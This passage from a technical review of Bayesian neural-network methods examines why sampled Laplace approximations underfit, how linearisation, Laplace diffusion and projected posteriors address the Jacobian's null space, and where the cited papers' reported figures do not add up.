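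| Method | FashionMNIST accuracy | FashionMNIST NLL | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP estimate | 91.4% | 0.258 | 80.9% | 0.605 |
| Sampled Laplace | 84.4% | 0.942 | 21.7% | 2.114 |
| Sampled Laplace, damped | 91.2% | 0.265 | 80.8% | 0.588 |
| Linearised Laplace | 92.3% | 0.244 | 81.4% | 0.601 |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes of small colour photographs, and uniform guessing would score 2.30. The damped version comes from earlier work by Ritter and colleagues, who reported good results without linearisation. Immer and colleagues attribute those results to damping, which can shrink the covariance and so keep the samples close to the MAP estimate.

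### The Gauss–Newton matrix assumes a linear model

Khan, Abedi and colleagues (2019), in *Approximate Inference Turns Deep Networks into Gaussian Processes*, constructed a linear model whose exact posterior is the Laplace approximation with the Gauss–Newton matrix. The model uses the Jacobians at the MAP estimate as its features and replaces the training targets with

$$\tilde y_n = J_n\theta_* - H_n^{-1} r_n,$$

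where $r_n$ is the gradient of $-\log p(y_n \mid f)$ with respect to the outputs. Its noise has covariance $H_n^{-1}$, and its prior is the usual Gaussian with precision $\alpha$. The standard formula for Bayesian linear regression gives the posterior precision $\sum_n J_n^\top H_n J_n + \alpha I$, as in the Laplace approximation, and the posterior mean

$$\left(\sum_n J_n^\top H_n J_n + \alpha I\right)^{-1}\left(\sum_n J_n^\top H_n J_n\,\theta_* - \sum_n J_n^\top r_n\right).$$

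At the MAP estimate the gradient of the loss is zero, so $-\sum_n J_n^\top r_n = \alpha\theta_*$, and the mean simplifies to $\theta_*$. The construction requires $H_n$ to be invertible, so a softmax classifier must have one logit fixed at zero.

Immer and colleagues conclude that the prediction should use the linear model too. They argue that the Gaussian is a sensible posterior for the linearised model, and that underfitting comes from using it with the full network instead. They illustrate this with a two-weight classifier whose logit is $5\tanh(wx + b)$, trained on points whose class depends on the sign of $x$. The true posterior is skewed and puts its mass on positive slopes $w$. The Laplace approximation is symmetric, so some of its samples have negative slopes, which make the network swap the two classes.

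The same samples affect the linearised predictive much less. Suppose the MAP estimate is $w = 2$, $b = 0$, and a sample has $w = -1$. At $x = 1$ the network's logit falls from 4.8 to −3.8, and the probability of the correct class falls from 99 to 2 per cent. The tanh is nearly flat at the MAP estimate, so the linear expansion lowers the logit only to 3.8, and the probability only to 98 per cent.

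The mismatch also occurs outside neural networks. *Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Tensor Network Kernel Machines* (2026) reports that linearisation helped on four datasets with a type of model whose weights are products of smaller factors, and gives the same explanation.

This argument makes the linearised predictive consistent but not necessarily accurate, since a linear model can have a coherent posterior and still predict badly. The argument also does not identify which weight changes cause the problem in a large network.

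### Splitting the covariance

Roy and colleagues locate the trouble in the null space of the Jacobian. Let the columns of $U_1$ be the eigenvectors of the pullback metric $G(\theta_*)$ with non-zero eigenvalues, let $\Lambda$ be the diagonal matrix of those eigenvalues, and let the columns of $U_2$ span the null space. The Laplace covariance then splits into two parts:

$$\Sigma = \left(G(\theta_*) + \alpha I\right)^{-1} = U_1(\Lambda + \alpha I)^{-1}U_1^\top + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,U_2U_2^\top.$$

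The left-hand part covers the image of $G$, the directions that change the training outputs to first order, and data reduce the variance there. The null-space part keeps its prior variance of $1/\alpha$ unless new observations remove directions from the null space.

Every sampled velocity is therefore a sum $v = v_{\text{im}} + v_{\text{null}}$. On the training inputs, the linearised model ignores the null-space part, because $Jv_{\text{null}} = 0$. The network itself generally does not. Its first-order change is zero, but for an output $f_c$ the second-order change

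$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,v_{\text{null}}^\top\,\nabla^2_\theta f_c(\theta_*, x_n)\,v_{\text{null}}$$

remains, and the prior alone determines how large $v_{\text{null}}$ is.

The network $w_1\mathrm{ReLU}(w_2x)$ shows how much this can matter. At the weights $(1, 2)$, with inputs 1 and 2, unit noise and prior precision 1, the metric has the eigenvalue 25 along $(2, 1)$ and 0 along $(1, -2)$. The Laplace variances are $1/26$ and 1. A null-space step of $k$ standard deviations leads to the weights $(1 + k/\sqrt5,\; 2 - 2k/\sqrt5)$, and for $k$ between $-2$ and 2 the slope of the function becomes

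$$w_1w_2 = 2\left(1 - \frac{k^2}{5}\right).$$

A step of one standard deviation lowers the slope from 2 to 1.6, and a step of two lowers it to 0.4. Steps in the opposite direction lower it by the same amount, so the errors do not cancel, and the average slope over such steps is about 1.6. The linearised model's slope stays at 2 throughout.

A step of one standard deviation along $(2, 1)$ changes the slope by about 0.44, which is reasonable uncertainty given two noisy observations. With 100 observations at each input, the change drops to 0.045, but a null-space step still lowers the slope by 0.4. Predictions from the sampled weights then fit the data far worse than the noise can justify.

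Strictly, $(1, 2)$ cannot be a MAP estimate under this prior, which favours weights of equal size. If the targets are 2.2 and 4.4, the MAP estimate is $(\sqrt2, \sqrt2)$. The problem is slightly worse there, because null-space steps of one and two standard deviations lower the slope to 1.5 and 0. The exact Hessian helps somewhat because it includes a term that the Gauss–Newton matrix omits. This term doubles the curvature along the null-space direction from 1 to 2, so a step of one standard deviation lowers the slope only to 1.75.

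Large networks have many more such directions. If the null space has 10,000 dimensions and $\alpha = 1$, a typical sample has a null-space part of length 100. Increasing $\alpha$ shortens it, but Roy and colleagues point out that a high prior precision also shrinks the predictive uncertainty to almost nothing.

The result also depends on which of the equivalent weight vectors training finds. The network computes the same function at $(4, \tfrac12)$ as at $(1, 2)$, but a null-space step of one standard deviation from $(4, \tfrac12)$ lowers the slope only to 1.88. The linearised predictive is far less sensitive to this choice. Its standard deviation for the slope is 0.439 at $(1, 2)$ and 0.444 at $(4, \tfrac12)$, and the small difference comes from the prior term $\alpha I$.

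### Is the null space responsible?

Roy and colleagues tested the explanation by varying the rank of the Gauss–Newton matrix. They trained a small convolutional network on MNIST and computed the matrix from subsets of the training images. Each image adds at most ten to the rank, so larger subsets leave a smaller null space. When they made sampled Laplace predictions with each matrix, training accuracy rose as the null space shrank.

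That trend fits the explanation, but adding images also increases the non-zero eigenvalues, which narrows the posterior in directions outside the null space. Accuracy could therefore rise even if the null space did no harm.

Another of their experiments separates the two causes better. They fitted a network with two hidden layers of ten units to a sine curve, then sampled the null-space part of its Laplace posterior separately from the rest. The null-space samples produced large uncertainty at the training points with the network itself, but none with the linearised model. They saw the same pattern in a two-class problem. Both networks are small, and the results are plots without summary numbers.

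Roy and colleagues observed that linearisation helps less with a diagonal approximation of the Gauss–Newton matrix, whose null space no longer matches that of the Jacobian. In the ReLU network at $(1, 2)$, the diagonal approximation has variances $1/21$ and $1/6$. It raises the standard deviation of the slope under the linearised predictive from 0.44 to 0.60, because it drops the weight correlation that reduces the slope's variance. It also lowers the variance along the null-space direction from 1 to 0.14, so linearisation can improve less on the sampled predictive.

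Underfitting can occur without an exact null space. The two-weight tanh classifier has a Jacobian of rank 2 as soon as it has two different inputs, yet its sampled predictive underfits. Underfitting depends on whether an eigenvalue is small compared with $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 1$, a direction with eigenvalue 0.01 keeps 99 per cent of its prior variance, so samples travel nearly as far along it as along a null-space direction. Confident classifiers have many small eigenvalues because their output metric is close to zero. The geometric explanation therefore works best if "null space" includes these nearly flat directions. It is then compatible with the account of Immer and colleagues, in which the linear expansion fails when samples travel far, since samples travel furthest where the data constrain them least.

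Miani (2026), one of the paper's lead authors, restates the problem in the doctoral thesis *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* as a misalignment between the shape of the posterior and the functional invariances of the model. A Gaussian spreads along straight lines, while the weights that compute the same function usually lie on curves.

### A random walk guided by the metric

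Roy and colleagues therefore replace the single Gaussian step with a random walk that consults the metric as it goes. For a positive-definite metric with matrix $R(\theta)$, their walk follows the stochastic differential equation

$$d\theta = \sqrt{2\tau}\,R(\theta)^{-1/2}\,dW + \tau\, b(\theta)\,dt, \qquad b_i(\theta) = \sum_{j=1}^{D}\frac{\partial (R^{-1})_{ij}}{\partial\theta_j}.$$

Here $W$ is ordinary Brownian motion, whose change over a time $h$ is Gaussian with covariance $hI$, and $\tau$ sets the speed. The factor $R^{-1/2}$ makes steps shorter in directions to which the metric assigns greater length. The drift $b$ accounts for how the metric changes from place to place.

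If the metric is constant, the drift is zero. Setting $R = G(\theta_*) + \alpha I$ and $\tau = \tfrac12$ and running the walk from $\theta_*$ for one unit of time gives exactly the ordinary Laplace approximation. To follow a changing metric, one divides the time into $T$ steps of size $h = 1/T$ and updates the metric at each step. This is the Euler–Maruyama scheme:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \sqrt{h}\,R(\theta_t)^{-1/2}\,\varepsilon_t, \qquad \varepsilon_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I).$$

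The scheme as used here leaves out the drift, which would require derivatives of the inverse metric. Roy and colleagues cite a bound on the error this causes, but the error need not be small. Under the metric $1/\theta^2$ on a single positive weight, Brownian motion from $\theta = 1$ should make $\log\theta$ standard normal after one unit of time. Without the drift, every sample is 0.61 times its correct value. With the drift as printed, every sample is 1.65 times its correct value, because the formula lacks a term that depends on the determinant of the metric. Both errors shrink if the metric hardly changes over the width of the posterior.

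The pullback metric has no inverse if it is degenerate, so the walk needs one of three modifications. Adding $\alpha I$ to the metric at every step makes it invertible but brings back the noise in the null space. Walking only along surfaces of constant training outputs gives a posterior confined to the null space, which later work developed. The version that Roy and colleagues tested on images, which they call Laplace diffusion, adds noise only in the image of $G$:

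1. Compute the $k$ largest eigenvalues of $G(\theta_t)$ and their eigenvectors, collected in $\Lambda_t$ and $U_t$.
2. Draw a vector $\varepsilon_t$ of $k$ independent standard normal numbers.
3. Move to $\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \sqrt{h}\,U_t(\Lambda_t + \alpha I)^{-1/2}\varepsilon_t$, and repeat until the time is up.

The sampled network then makes predictions without linearisation. On the training inputs, a single step of size $h = 1$ followed by a linearised prediction gives the same distribution of outputs as linearised Laplace, provided $k$ covers every non-zero eigenvalue. Null-space noise doesn't affect the linearised model's outputs on those inputs, so removing it leaves their distribution unchanged. Roy and colleagues call linearised Laplace a one-step version of their diffusion in this sense. With each further step, the directions of the noise can change as the null space changes.

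The equivalence does not hold at new inputs, where null-space directions can change the output. In the earlier example of the straight line $\theta_1x + \theta_2$, with one observation at $x = 1$, noise variance 0.01 and prior precision 1, the linearised and exact posteriors both give the output at $x = 3$ a standard deviation of 1.4. Removing the null-space part reduces this to 0.2. At $x = 1$, the standard deviation is 0.1 with or without that part. Laplace diffusion thus preserves the fit to the training data by removing much of the uncertainty that should appear away from them.

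### What the theorems cover

The paper's theorems about distances and quotient spaces rest on conditions that ordinary networks violate. One further theorem concerns predictions. It applies to a diffusion along the surface of weights that give the same training outputs as $\theta_*$, and it has two parts:

1. The predictive variance is zero at every training input.
2. The variance is positive at a new input if the surface contains a weight vector that a path of constant training outputs joins to $\theta_*$, but that no such path joins to $\theta_*$ while also keeping the output at the new input constant.

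The first part holds because all the sampled networks agree on the training data. For the second, we can follow a path from $\theta_*$ to that weight vector along which the training outputs stay constant. The output at the new input must change somewhere along this path, or it would be the same at both ends. The variance is then positive as long as the diffusion can reach every part of the surface. The surface exists, at least near $\theta_*$, if the Jacobian has as many independent rows as there are training outputs.

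Roy and colleagues say their diffusion posterior provably does not underfit. The proof covers only diffusion along directions that keep the outputs constant, whereas the image experiments use Laplace diffusion, which moves in directions that change them. The proof also assumes that samples stay exactly on the surface of constant outputs, but a computer takes straight steps of finite size, which drift off it.

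### Image classification and unfamiliar inputs

The main experiments used a network with 44,000 weights for MNIST and FashionMNIST and a residual network with about 272,000 weights for CIFAR-10. Each method that samples weights from a Laplace posterior or the diffusion used 20 samples. The baselines included last-layer Laplace, which treats only the final weights as uncertain, and SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to the weights that stochastic gradient descent visits late in training. These are the paper's extended results:

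| Method | MNIST accuracy | MNIST NLL | FashionMNIST accuracy | FashionMNIST NLL | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace diffusion | 98.6% | 0.040 | 90.6% | 0.275 | 88.9% | 0.403 |
| Sampled Laplace | 15.7% | 3.669 | 9.8% | 4.507 | 71.7% | 0.997 |
| Linearised Laplace | 93.0% | 0.295 | 86.2% | 0.423 | 86.3% | 0.614 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 98.7% | 0.047 | 90.1% | 0.280 | 89.9% | 0.343 |
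| Diagonal Laplace | 97.6% | 0.078 | 88.9% | 0.323 | – | – |
| SWAG | 98.9% | 0.032 | 91.1% | 0.259 | 88.4% | 0.393 |
| MAP estimate | 98.8% | 0.042 | 90.4% | 0.279 | 91.3% | 0.333 |

Laplace diffusion clearly outperforms both sampled and linearised Laplace, but it is about level with the single MAP network on the first two datasets and worse on CIFAR-10. SWAG has a lower negative log-likelihood than the diffusion on all three. The diffusion therefore corrects the loss in performance that sampling causes, but it does not improve on the MAP network.

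The table in the body of the paper gives somewhat better CIFAR-10 results for the diffusion, with 90.5 per cent accuracy and a negative log-likelihood of 0.345, but these still do not beat the MAP network. The table also lists a negative log-likelihood of 0.001 on FashionMNIST, which is impossible at 90.6 per cent accuracy. Every misclassified image has a loss of at least 0.69, so the errors alone add at least 0.065 to the average.

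The calibration results need similar caution, because the paper's figures are not comparable with those from other studies. On MNIST, it reports an expected calibration error of 14.6 per cent for the diffusion, which has an average confidence of 98.8 per cent and an accuracy of 98.6 per cent. In any bin, the gap between accuracy and confidence cannot exceed the sum of their distances from 100 per cent, so the error as usually defined can be at most about 2.6 per cent. The paper must therefore have calculated it differently.

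Linearised Laplace was also at a disadvantage because Roy and colleagues tuned the prior precision for sampled Laplace, then used the same value for linearised Laplace and the diffusion. Sharing a prior isolates the effect of the sampling method, but the prior may suit some methods badly. When Immer and colleagues tuned each method separately, linearised Laplace was slightly more accurate than the MAP network on both image datasets they tested, whereas in Roy and colleagues' experiments it was four to six percentage points less accurate.

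For unfamiliar inputs, the paper reports AUROC:

| Method | MNIST against FashionMNIST | MNIST against KMNIST | FashionMNIST against MNIST | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 against SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace diffusion | 0.911 | 0.930 | 0.759 | 0.851 | 0.862 |
| Sampled Laplace | 0.515 | 0.507 | 0.495 | 0.687 | 0.599 |
| Linearised Laplace | 0.715 | 0.757 | 0.625 | 0.837 | 0.854 |
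| Last-layer Laplace | 0.904 | 0.935 | 0.761 | 0.864 | 0.868 |
| SWAG | 0.949 | 0.947 | 0.817 | 0.845 | 0.876 |
| MAP estimate | 0.907 | 0.938 | 0.757 | 0.873 | 0.878 |

In each column heading, the training dataset comes first. CIFAR-100 contains photographs from 100 other classes, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers. The diffusion again beats sampled and linearised Laplace, but it does not consistently beat the MAP network, which needs no posterior. The second result is to be expected, because the diffusion discards null-space uncertainty.

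The diffusion also ignores many directions that are not in the null space. It computed at most 2,000 eigenvectors for the network with 44,000 weights and at most 5,000 for the one with 272,000, so its noise covers less than 5 per cent of the dimensions in the first and less than 2 per cent in the second. Sampled Laplace assigns the full prior variance to every remaining direction, even one with a small non-zero eigenvalue. This may make sampled Laplace look worse than it would with an exact calculation.

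The image experiments lack an obvious control, a single straight step that uses the same eigenvectors at the MAP estimate and never updates them. In the ReLU network at $(1, 2)$, a straight step of two standard deviations along $(2, 1)$ gives a slope of 2.94, close to the linearised prediction of 2.88. If large networks behave similarly, most of the improvement comes from leaving out the null-space noise, and following the metric adds little. The experiments also omit the geodesic methods of 2023.

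Following the metric requires much more computation than ordinary Laplace. Finding $k$ eigenvectors with the Lanczos method takes on the order of $Dk^2$ operations and memory for $Dk$ numbers, and Roy and colleagues used H100 GPUs for it. With their step size of 0.05 for the smaller network, one unit of time takes 20 steps, so twenty samples need around 400 decompositions, while ordinary Laplace needs one. They acknowledge the longer running time and are unsure whether the usual faster approximations of the Gauss–Newton matrix would work, because these break the invariance that motivates the method.

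### Why consistent coordinates do not cure underfitting

In *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*, Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023) study a different kind of invariance, invariance under coordinate changes, and explicitly leave symmetries between equivalent weights to future work.

Their starting point is an objection to measuring how flat a minimum is. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) showed that a change of coordinates can make a minimum look much flatter or sharper without changing the network's predictions. For example, rewriting the loss $\theta^2/2$ in terms of $\psi = 10\theta$ reduces its second derivative from 1 to 0.01.

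Kristiadi and colleagues trace the inconsistency to a metric that people use without writing down. Measuring curvature per unit of $\theta$ assumes the metric 1. In the new coordinate, the same metric is 0.01, and the ratio of curvature to metric is 1 in both. In general, let $K$ be the Jacobian of the coordinate change. At a minimum, the Hessian $H$ and the metric $R$ transform in the same way:

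$$\hat H = K^{-\top}HK^{-1}, \qquad \hat R = K^{-\top}RK^{-1}, \qquad \hat R^{-1}\hat H = K\left(R^{-1}H\right)K^{-1}.$$

The determinant, trace and eigenvalues of $R^{-1}H$ therefore stay the same. This holds for every positive-definite metric, including the identity, as long as one transforms the metric along with the parameters. The Fisher metric is convenient because automatic differentiation transforms it correctly without extra work, but invariance alone is no reason to prefer it. The same principle makes gradient descent invariant in the limit of small steps and also applies to the Hausdorff MAP.

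Kristiadi and colleagues computed the Laplace estimate of the log marginal likelihood for one trained network, first in the usual coordinates and then after WeightNorm, which describes a weight vector by its length and direction. The estimates were −212.7 and −227.1, although the network and its loss had not changed. A model comparison based on these figures could lead someone to prefer one description of a network over another description of the same network. The gap arises partly because WeightNorm adds a redundant parameter and partly because the determinant of the Hessian depends on the coordinates. With the correct transformation, the two values agree.

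The ReLU network shows why this consistency does not prevent underfitting. Rescaling the weights from $(1, 2)$ to $(4, \tfrac12)$ is a linear map that preserves $w_1w_2$. If we transform the whole Laplace covariance with the same map, including the part from the prior, samples around the new weights compute exactly the same functions as samples around the old ones. A null-space step of one standard deviation then lowers the slope to 1.6 at both places, instead of 1.6 at the old weights and 1.88 at the new ones, so both posteriors still underfit.

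Changing coordinates can remove the underfitting, but only by changing the posterior. Suppose we describe positive weights by the product $w_1w_2$ and the logarithm of the ratio $w_1/w_2$, and place a new Gaussian prior on them. The output at positive inputs is linear in the product and independent of the ratio, so null-space steps leave it unchanged and the sampled and linearised predictives are identical. Kristiadi and colleagues would describe this as a change of metric, because a Gaussian with equal variances in the new coordinates does not correspond to one in the old coordinates. Their rules show that the metric has changed but give no reason to prefer either posterior. The argument of Roy and colleagues gives a reason to prefer the posterior whose null-space steps follow the curves of equal outputs.

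The two papers also treat degenerate metrics differently. Kristiadi and colleagues require a positive definite metric but accept any such metric, including a pullback metric with a multiple of the identity added. They concede that the result can no longer be interpreted as a pullback from the space of distributions. Roy and colleagues keep the degeneracy because it identifies the equivalent weights. But their diffusion separates the image from the null space by Euclidean orthogonality and omits the drift, so running it in new coordinates generally gives a different posterior. To get the same posterior in any coordinates, they would need to transform the Euclidean metric along with the weights, as Kristiadi and colleagues recommend, and restore the full drift.

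## Posteriors that move only where training outputs stay fixed (2024 to 2026)

Laplace diffusion keeps the noise that changes the training outputs and discards the null-space noise, so it loses much of the uncertainty away from the data. Miani, Roy and Hauberg (2024), in *Bayes without Underfitting*, instead use a posterior that spreads only within the null space. This noise can ruin the original network's predictions, so they predict with the linearised network.

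### The projected posterior

Let $P$ be the matrix that projects a weight change onto the directions that change the training outputs to first order. If the rows of the stacked Jacobian are independent, $P = J^\top(JJ^\top)^{-1}J$. The matrix $I - P$ then projects onto the null space, and the projected posterior is

$$q(\theta) = \mathcal{N}\left(\theta_*,\; \tfrac{1}{\alpha}(I - P)\right).$$

Its covariance is the null-space part of the Laplace covariance, with the rest removed. Every sample has the form $\theta_* + (I-P)\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a draw from $\mathcal{N}(0, \alpha^{-1}I)$. Because $J(I-P) = 0$, the linearised output at every training input is exactly that of the MAP network. At a new input $x$, the output has covariance

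$$\tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,J(x)\,(I-P)\,J(x)^\top,$$

which is non-zero whenever some row of $J(x)$ is not a combination of the training rows.

For the straight line $\theta_1x + \theta_2$ with one observation at $x = 1$ and $\alpha = 1$, the projected posterior gives an output standard deviation of $|x-1|/\sqrt2$, which is 0 at the observation and 1.41 at $x = 3$. With a noise variance of 0.01, the exact posterior gives 0.1 and 1.43 at these points, close to the projected values. With a noise variance of 1, the exact standard deviation at $x = 1$ is 0.82, but the projected posterior still gives 0.

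The projected posterior is exact if the model is linear in its weights, the observations have no noise and the trained network fits them perfectly. Only weights in $\theta_* + \text{null}(J)$ then remain possible. Restricting the Gaussian prior to this set gives a Gaussian with covariance $\alpha^{-1}(I-P)$, centred on the point of the set closest to the prior mean. That point is $\theta_*$ if training found the smallest weights that fit the data, or if the prior mean is $\theta_*$.

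For noisy data, Miani and colleagues bound the difference between this covariance and the full Laplace covariance by $1/(\tau+\alpha)$, where $\tau$ is the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of the Gauss–Newton matrix. The bound is weak if $\tau$ is small. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\tau = 0.01$, it is 0.99, almost as large as the largest eigenvalue of the projected covariance, which is 1.

Miani and colleagues also argue that linearised Laplace underfits because its variance at the training inputs is positive. This does not follow from their own definition of underfitting, which requires the average prediction on the training data to differ from the MAP prediction. The average output of linearised Laplace equals the MAP output everywhere. Some variance is also correct if the data are noisy, as the exact posterior for the straight line shows. The argument is stronger for classifiers, because variance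 in the logits makes the averaged probabilities less confident even when the average logits are right. They restrict their definition to data with little noise, such as clearly labelled images, and leave noisier data as an open problem.

### Sampling batch by batch

Computing $P$ directly would require inverting a matrix with as many rows as there are training outputs, which is 600,000 for MNIST. Miani and colleagues avoid this by splitting the Jacobian into batches $J_1, \dots, J_B$. A weight change leaves all the training outputs unchanged exactly when it leaves those of every batch unchanged, so the null space of $J$ is the intersection of the batches' null spaces. To reach an intersection of subspaces, one can project onto each in turn and repeat, a method that goes back to John von Neumann. The sampler works as follows:

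1. Draw a random weight change $v$ from $\mathcal{N}(0, \alpha^{-1}I)$.
2. For the first batch, compute the output change $J_1v$ with a linearised forward pass.
3. Solve a small linear system with the matrix $J_1J_1^\top$, then map the result back to weight space with a backward pass. This gives $J_1^\top(J_1J_1^\top)^{-1}J_1v$, the part of $v$ that affects the first batch.
4. Subtract that part from $v$, and do the same for each of the other batches.
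5. Go through all the batches again until $v$ hardly changes, then add it to $\theta_*$.

With 16 images and ten outputs per image, the small matrix is 160 × 160. The software can compute the inverses once and store them, although for MNIST they contain about 96 million numbers, far more than the number of weights in a small network.

Several passes are necessary because correcting for one batch can undo part of the correction for another. For example, the quadratic $\theta_1 + \theta_2x + \theta_3x^2$ with one observation at $x = 1$ and one at $x = 0$, each in its own batch, has Jacobians $(1,1,1)$ and $(1,0,0)$. Starting from $v = (0,2,0)$, the first pass gives $(0, \tfrac43, -\tfrac23)$ and the second gives $(0, \tfrac{10}{9}, -\tfrac89)$. The passes converge to $(0,1,-1)$, and each one cuts the remaining error to a third. This limit adds $x - x^2$ to the function, which leaves the outputs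 at both observed inputs unchanged.

This example contradicts the convergence rate in the paper. Miani and colleagues compute the rate by multiplying one squared cosine per batch, based on the smallest angle between that batch's Jacobian rows and those of any other batch. Here both factors are $\tfrac13$, so their formula gives a rate of $\tfrac19$ per pass. With three or more batches, the formula can be even less accurate. If one batch is orthogonal to all the others, its factor is zero and the formula predicts convergence in a single pass, even if the other batches still interfere with each other. The method does converge, but users cannot rely on the stated bound to decide when to stop.

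Stopping early may also be the source of the useful uncertainty in experiments with small networks. A small network trained on MNIST, such as the one Roy and colleagues used, has far fewer weights than training outputs, so its null space may be empty or contain only directions, such as rescalings, that change no output anywhere. If it is empty, the samples all return to $\theta_*$ as the number of passes grows, and the uncertainty disappears. With fewer passes, some movement remains in directions that barely affect the training outputs, because each projection shrinks that movement only slightly.

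One pass over the training data takes about as much computation as one epoch of training. Miani and colleagues used 1,000 iterations for their small image classifiers and 15 for a transformer with 28 million weights. If each iteration is a full pass, as in their analysis of the running time, a single sample for the image classifiers takes about as much computation as 1,000 epochs.

### Preserving the loss instead of the outputs

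Networks with many outputs make even the batch matrices large. With 1,000 classes, 16 images give a 16,000 × 16,000 matrix. Miani and colleagues therefore propose a loss-projected posterior, which replaces the $C$ Jacobian rows of each example with a single row, the gradient of that example's loss:

$$\nabla_\theta\left[-\log p(y_n \mid f(\theta, x_n))\right]^\top = r_n^\top J_n.$$

The batch matrix for 16 images is then 16 × 16, regardless of the number of classes. To first order, the samples keep the loss on each training example constant, but they can still change the outputs.

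This weaker constraint can allow too much movement. If a regression network fits its data exactly, every $r_n$ is zero and so is every gradient. The constraint then removes no directions, and the posterior spreads over the whole weight space like the prior. Yet the ordinary projected posterior is best justified when the network fits noise-free data exactly.

For a softmax classifier the gradients do not vanish completely, but the samples still cannot improve the fit. The loss is convex in the logits, so it lies on or above its first-order expansion. A linearised sample that leaves this expansion unchanged therefore cannot lower the loss on a training example, so the averaged prediction never gives the correct class more probability than the MAP network does.

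Miani and colleagues expect the variant to improve calibration by making misclassified examples less confident. Their argument assumes that the true class's probability stays fixed while the other classes' probabilities change. Large steps break this assumption because the loss is constant only to first order.

### What agreement with the MAP network shows

The first image experiments used LeNet for MNIST and FashionMNIST, and a residual network for CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Each Bayesian method used 30 samples. These are the test results on two of the datasets:

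| Method | MNIST confidence | MNIST accuracy | MNIST NLL | CIFAR-10 confidence | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP estimate | 98.1% | 97.7% | 0.080 | 95.2% | 89.4% | 0.422 |
| Projected posterior | 98.1% | 97.7% | 0.080 | 95.2% | 89.4% | 0.422 |
| Loss-projected posterior | 81.3% | 94.9% | 1.225 | 70.1% | 85.5% | 2.643 |
| SWAG | 98.2% | 98.2% | 0.064 | 91.4% | 86.5% | 0.445 |
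| Last-layer Laplace | 97.7% | 97.5% | 0.090 | 94.4% | 89.4% | 0.406 |
| Diagonal Laplace | 95.1% | 97.5% | 0.129 | 93.4% | 87.2% | 0.465 |

The projected posterior reproduces the MAP network almost exactly. The theory guarantees this only on the training inputs, so the result shows that sampling does not hurt performance on new images of the same kind. It does not show that the posterior's uncertainty is right, because any posterior narrow enough would also match the MAP network. On CIFAR-10, the MAP network's confidence exceeds its accuracy by about six percentage points, and the projected posterior does not correct this overconfidence.

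How narrow the posterior was is unclear. Miani and colleagues set the prior precision with a formula meant to maximise an approximate marginal likelihood, but the printed formula is upside down. Their own derivative is zero at

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{rank}(J)}{\lVert\theta_*\rVert^2},$$

and the paper gives the reciprocal. With a rank of 40,000 and a squared norm of 400, the correct value would be 100 and the printed one 0.01, which makes the variance 10,000 times larger. Miani's 2026 doctoral thesis reports the same results but gives the prior precision as 1.

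The calibration figures are also wrong. For the MAP network on MNIST, the paper lists an expected calibration error of 0.787. With 98.1 per cent confidence and 97.7 per cent accuracy, the error as usually defined cannot exceed about 0.04. The paper also lists a Brier score, the average squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the true label, of 1.775, but here it cannot exceed about 0.08. Miani's thesis repeats both columns unchanged. A mismatch between predictions and labels is a plausible cause, because a confident ten-class classifier scored against shuffled labels would get a Brier score of about 1.8.

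The mistake reverses one of the paper's conclusions. On MNIST, the loss-projected posterior is worse calibrated than the MAP network, although the paper reports a lower calibration error for it (0.666 against 0.787). Calibration error is always at least the gap between average confidence and average accuracy, which is 0.136 for the loss-projected posterior, while the MAP network's error is at most 0.04. On CIFAR-10, the loss-projected posterior has a negative log-likelihood of 2.643, worse than the 2.30 for uniform guessing.

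### Detecting unfamiliar images

To test whether the variance is informative, Miani and colleagues used the largest variance among an image's logits as its uncertainty score. The scale of the posterior does not affect AUROC in this test, because multiplying every variance by the same number leaves the ranking unchanged. In each column heading, the training dataset comes first:

| Method | MNIST against FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST against MNIST | FashionMNIST against KMNIST | CIFAR-10 against SVHN | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 |
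|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP estimate | 0.924 | 0.714 | 0.664 | 0.874 | 0.816 |
| Projected posterior | 0.926 | 0.861 | 0.867 | 0.881 | 0.836 |
| Loss-projected posterior | 0.899 | 0.914 | 0.907 | 0.863 | 0.800 |
| SWAG | 0.917 | 0.685 | 0.655 | 0.798 | 0.782 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 0.793 | 0.768 | 0.699 | 0.811 | 0.801 |
| Diagonal Laplace | 0.772 | 0.726 | 0.683 | 0.836 | 0.806 |

The projected posterior improves much on the MAP network for networks trained on FashionMNIST, but by at most 0.02 in the other columns. The loss-projected posterior has the best detection on FashionMNIST even though its predictions are poor, so good detection does not require good predictive probabilities.

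Two differences between the methods make it hard to attribute the results to the projection alone. The MAP network's score is its highest class probability rather than a variance. The projected posteriors also use linearised predictions, while last-layer and diagonal Laplace use the network itself. The comparison does not include full linearised Laplace.

In an experiment on CelebA, a collection of photographs of famous faces, researchers trained a network with 3.9 million weights after removing all the faces that were bald or had eyeglasses or a moustache, then tested whether it would flag those faces. The projected posterior scored 0.81, 0.75 and 0.66 for the three groups. Linearised Laplace, using 300 leading eigenvectors, scored 0.80, 0.74 and 0.64, and an ensemble of ten networks scored 0.71, 0.74 and 0.61. A version of the projected posterior that also used leading eigenvectors had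 the same averages as linearised Laplace. The benefit here therefore comes mainly from identifying the directions that the data determine, and removing those directions completely adds almost nothing.

The largest test applied the loss-projected posterior to a Swin transformer with 28 million weights, trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. With five samples, accuracy fell from 72.6 to 71.6 per cent and the negative log-likelihood rose from 1.358 to 1.427. The calibration error improved from 0.136 to 0.107, a plausible figure this time. AUROC for photographs of places rose from 0.751 to 0.756, a gain too small to mean much without error bars. The experiment shows that the method can run on a model of this size, but does not show that using it is worthwhile.

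### The Sketched Lanczos score

Flagging unfamiliar inputs requires only the variance, not samples of the weights. With $\alpha = 1$, the variances of all the outputs at $x$ add up to

$$\mathrm{tr}\left[J(x)(I-P)J(x)^\top\right] = \lVert J(x)\rVert_F^2 - \lVert J(x)\,U\rVert_F^2,$$

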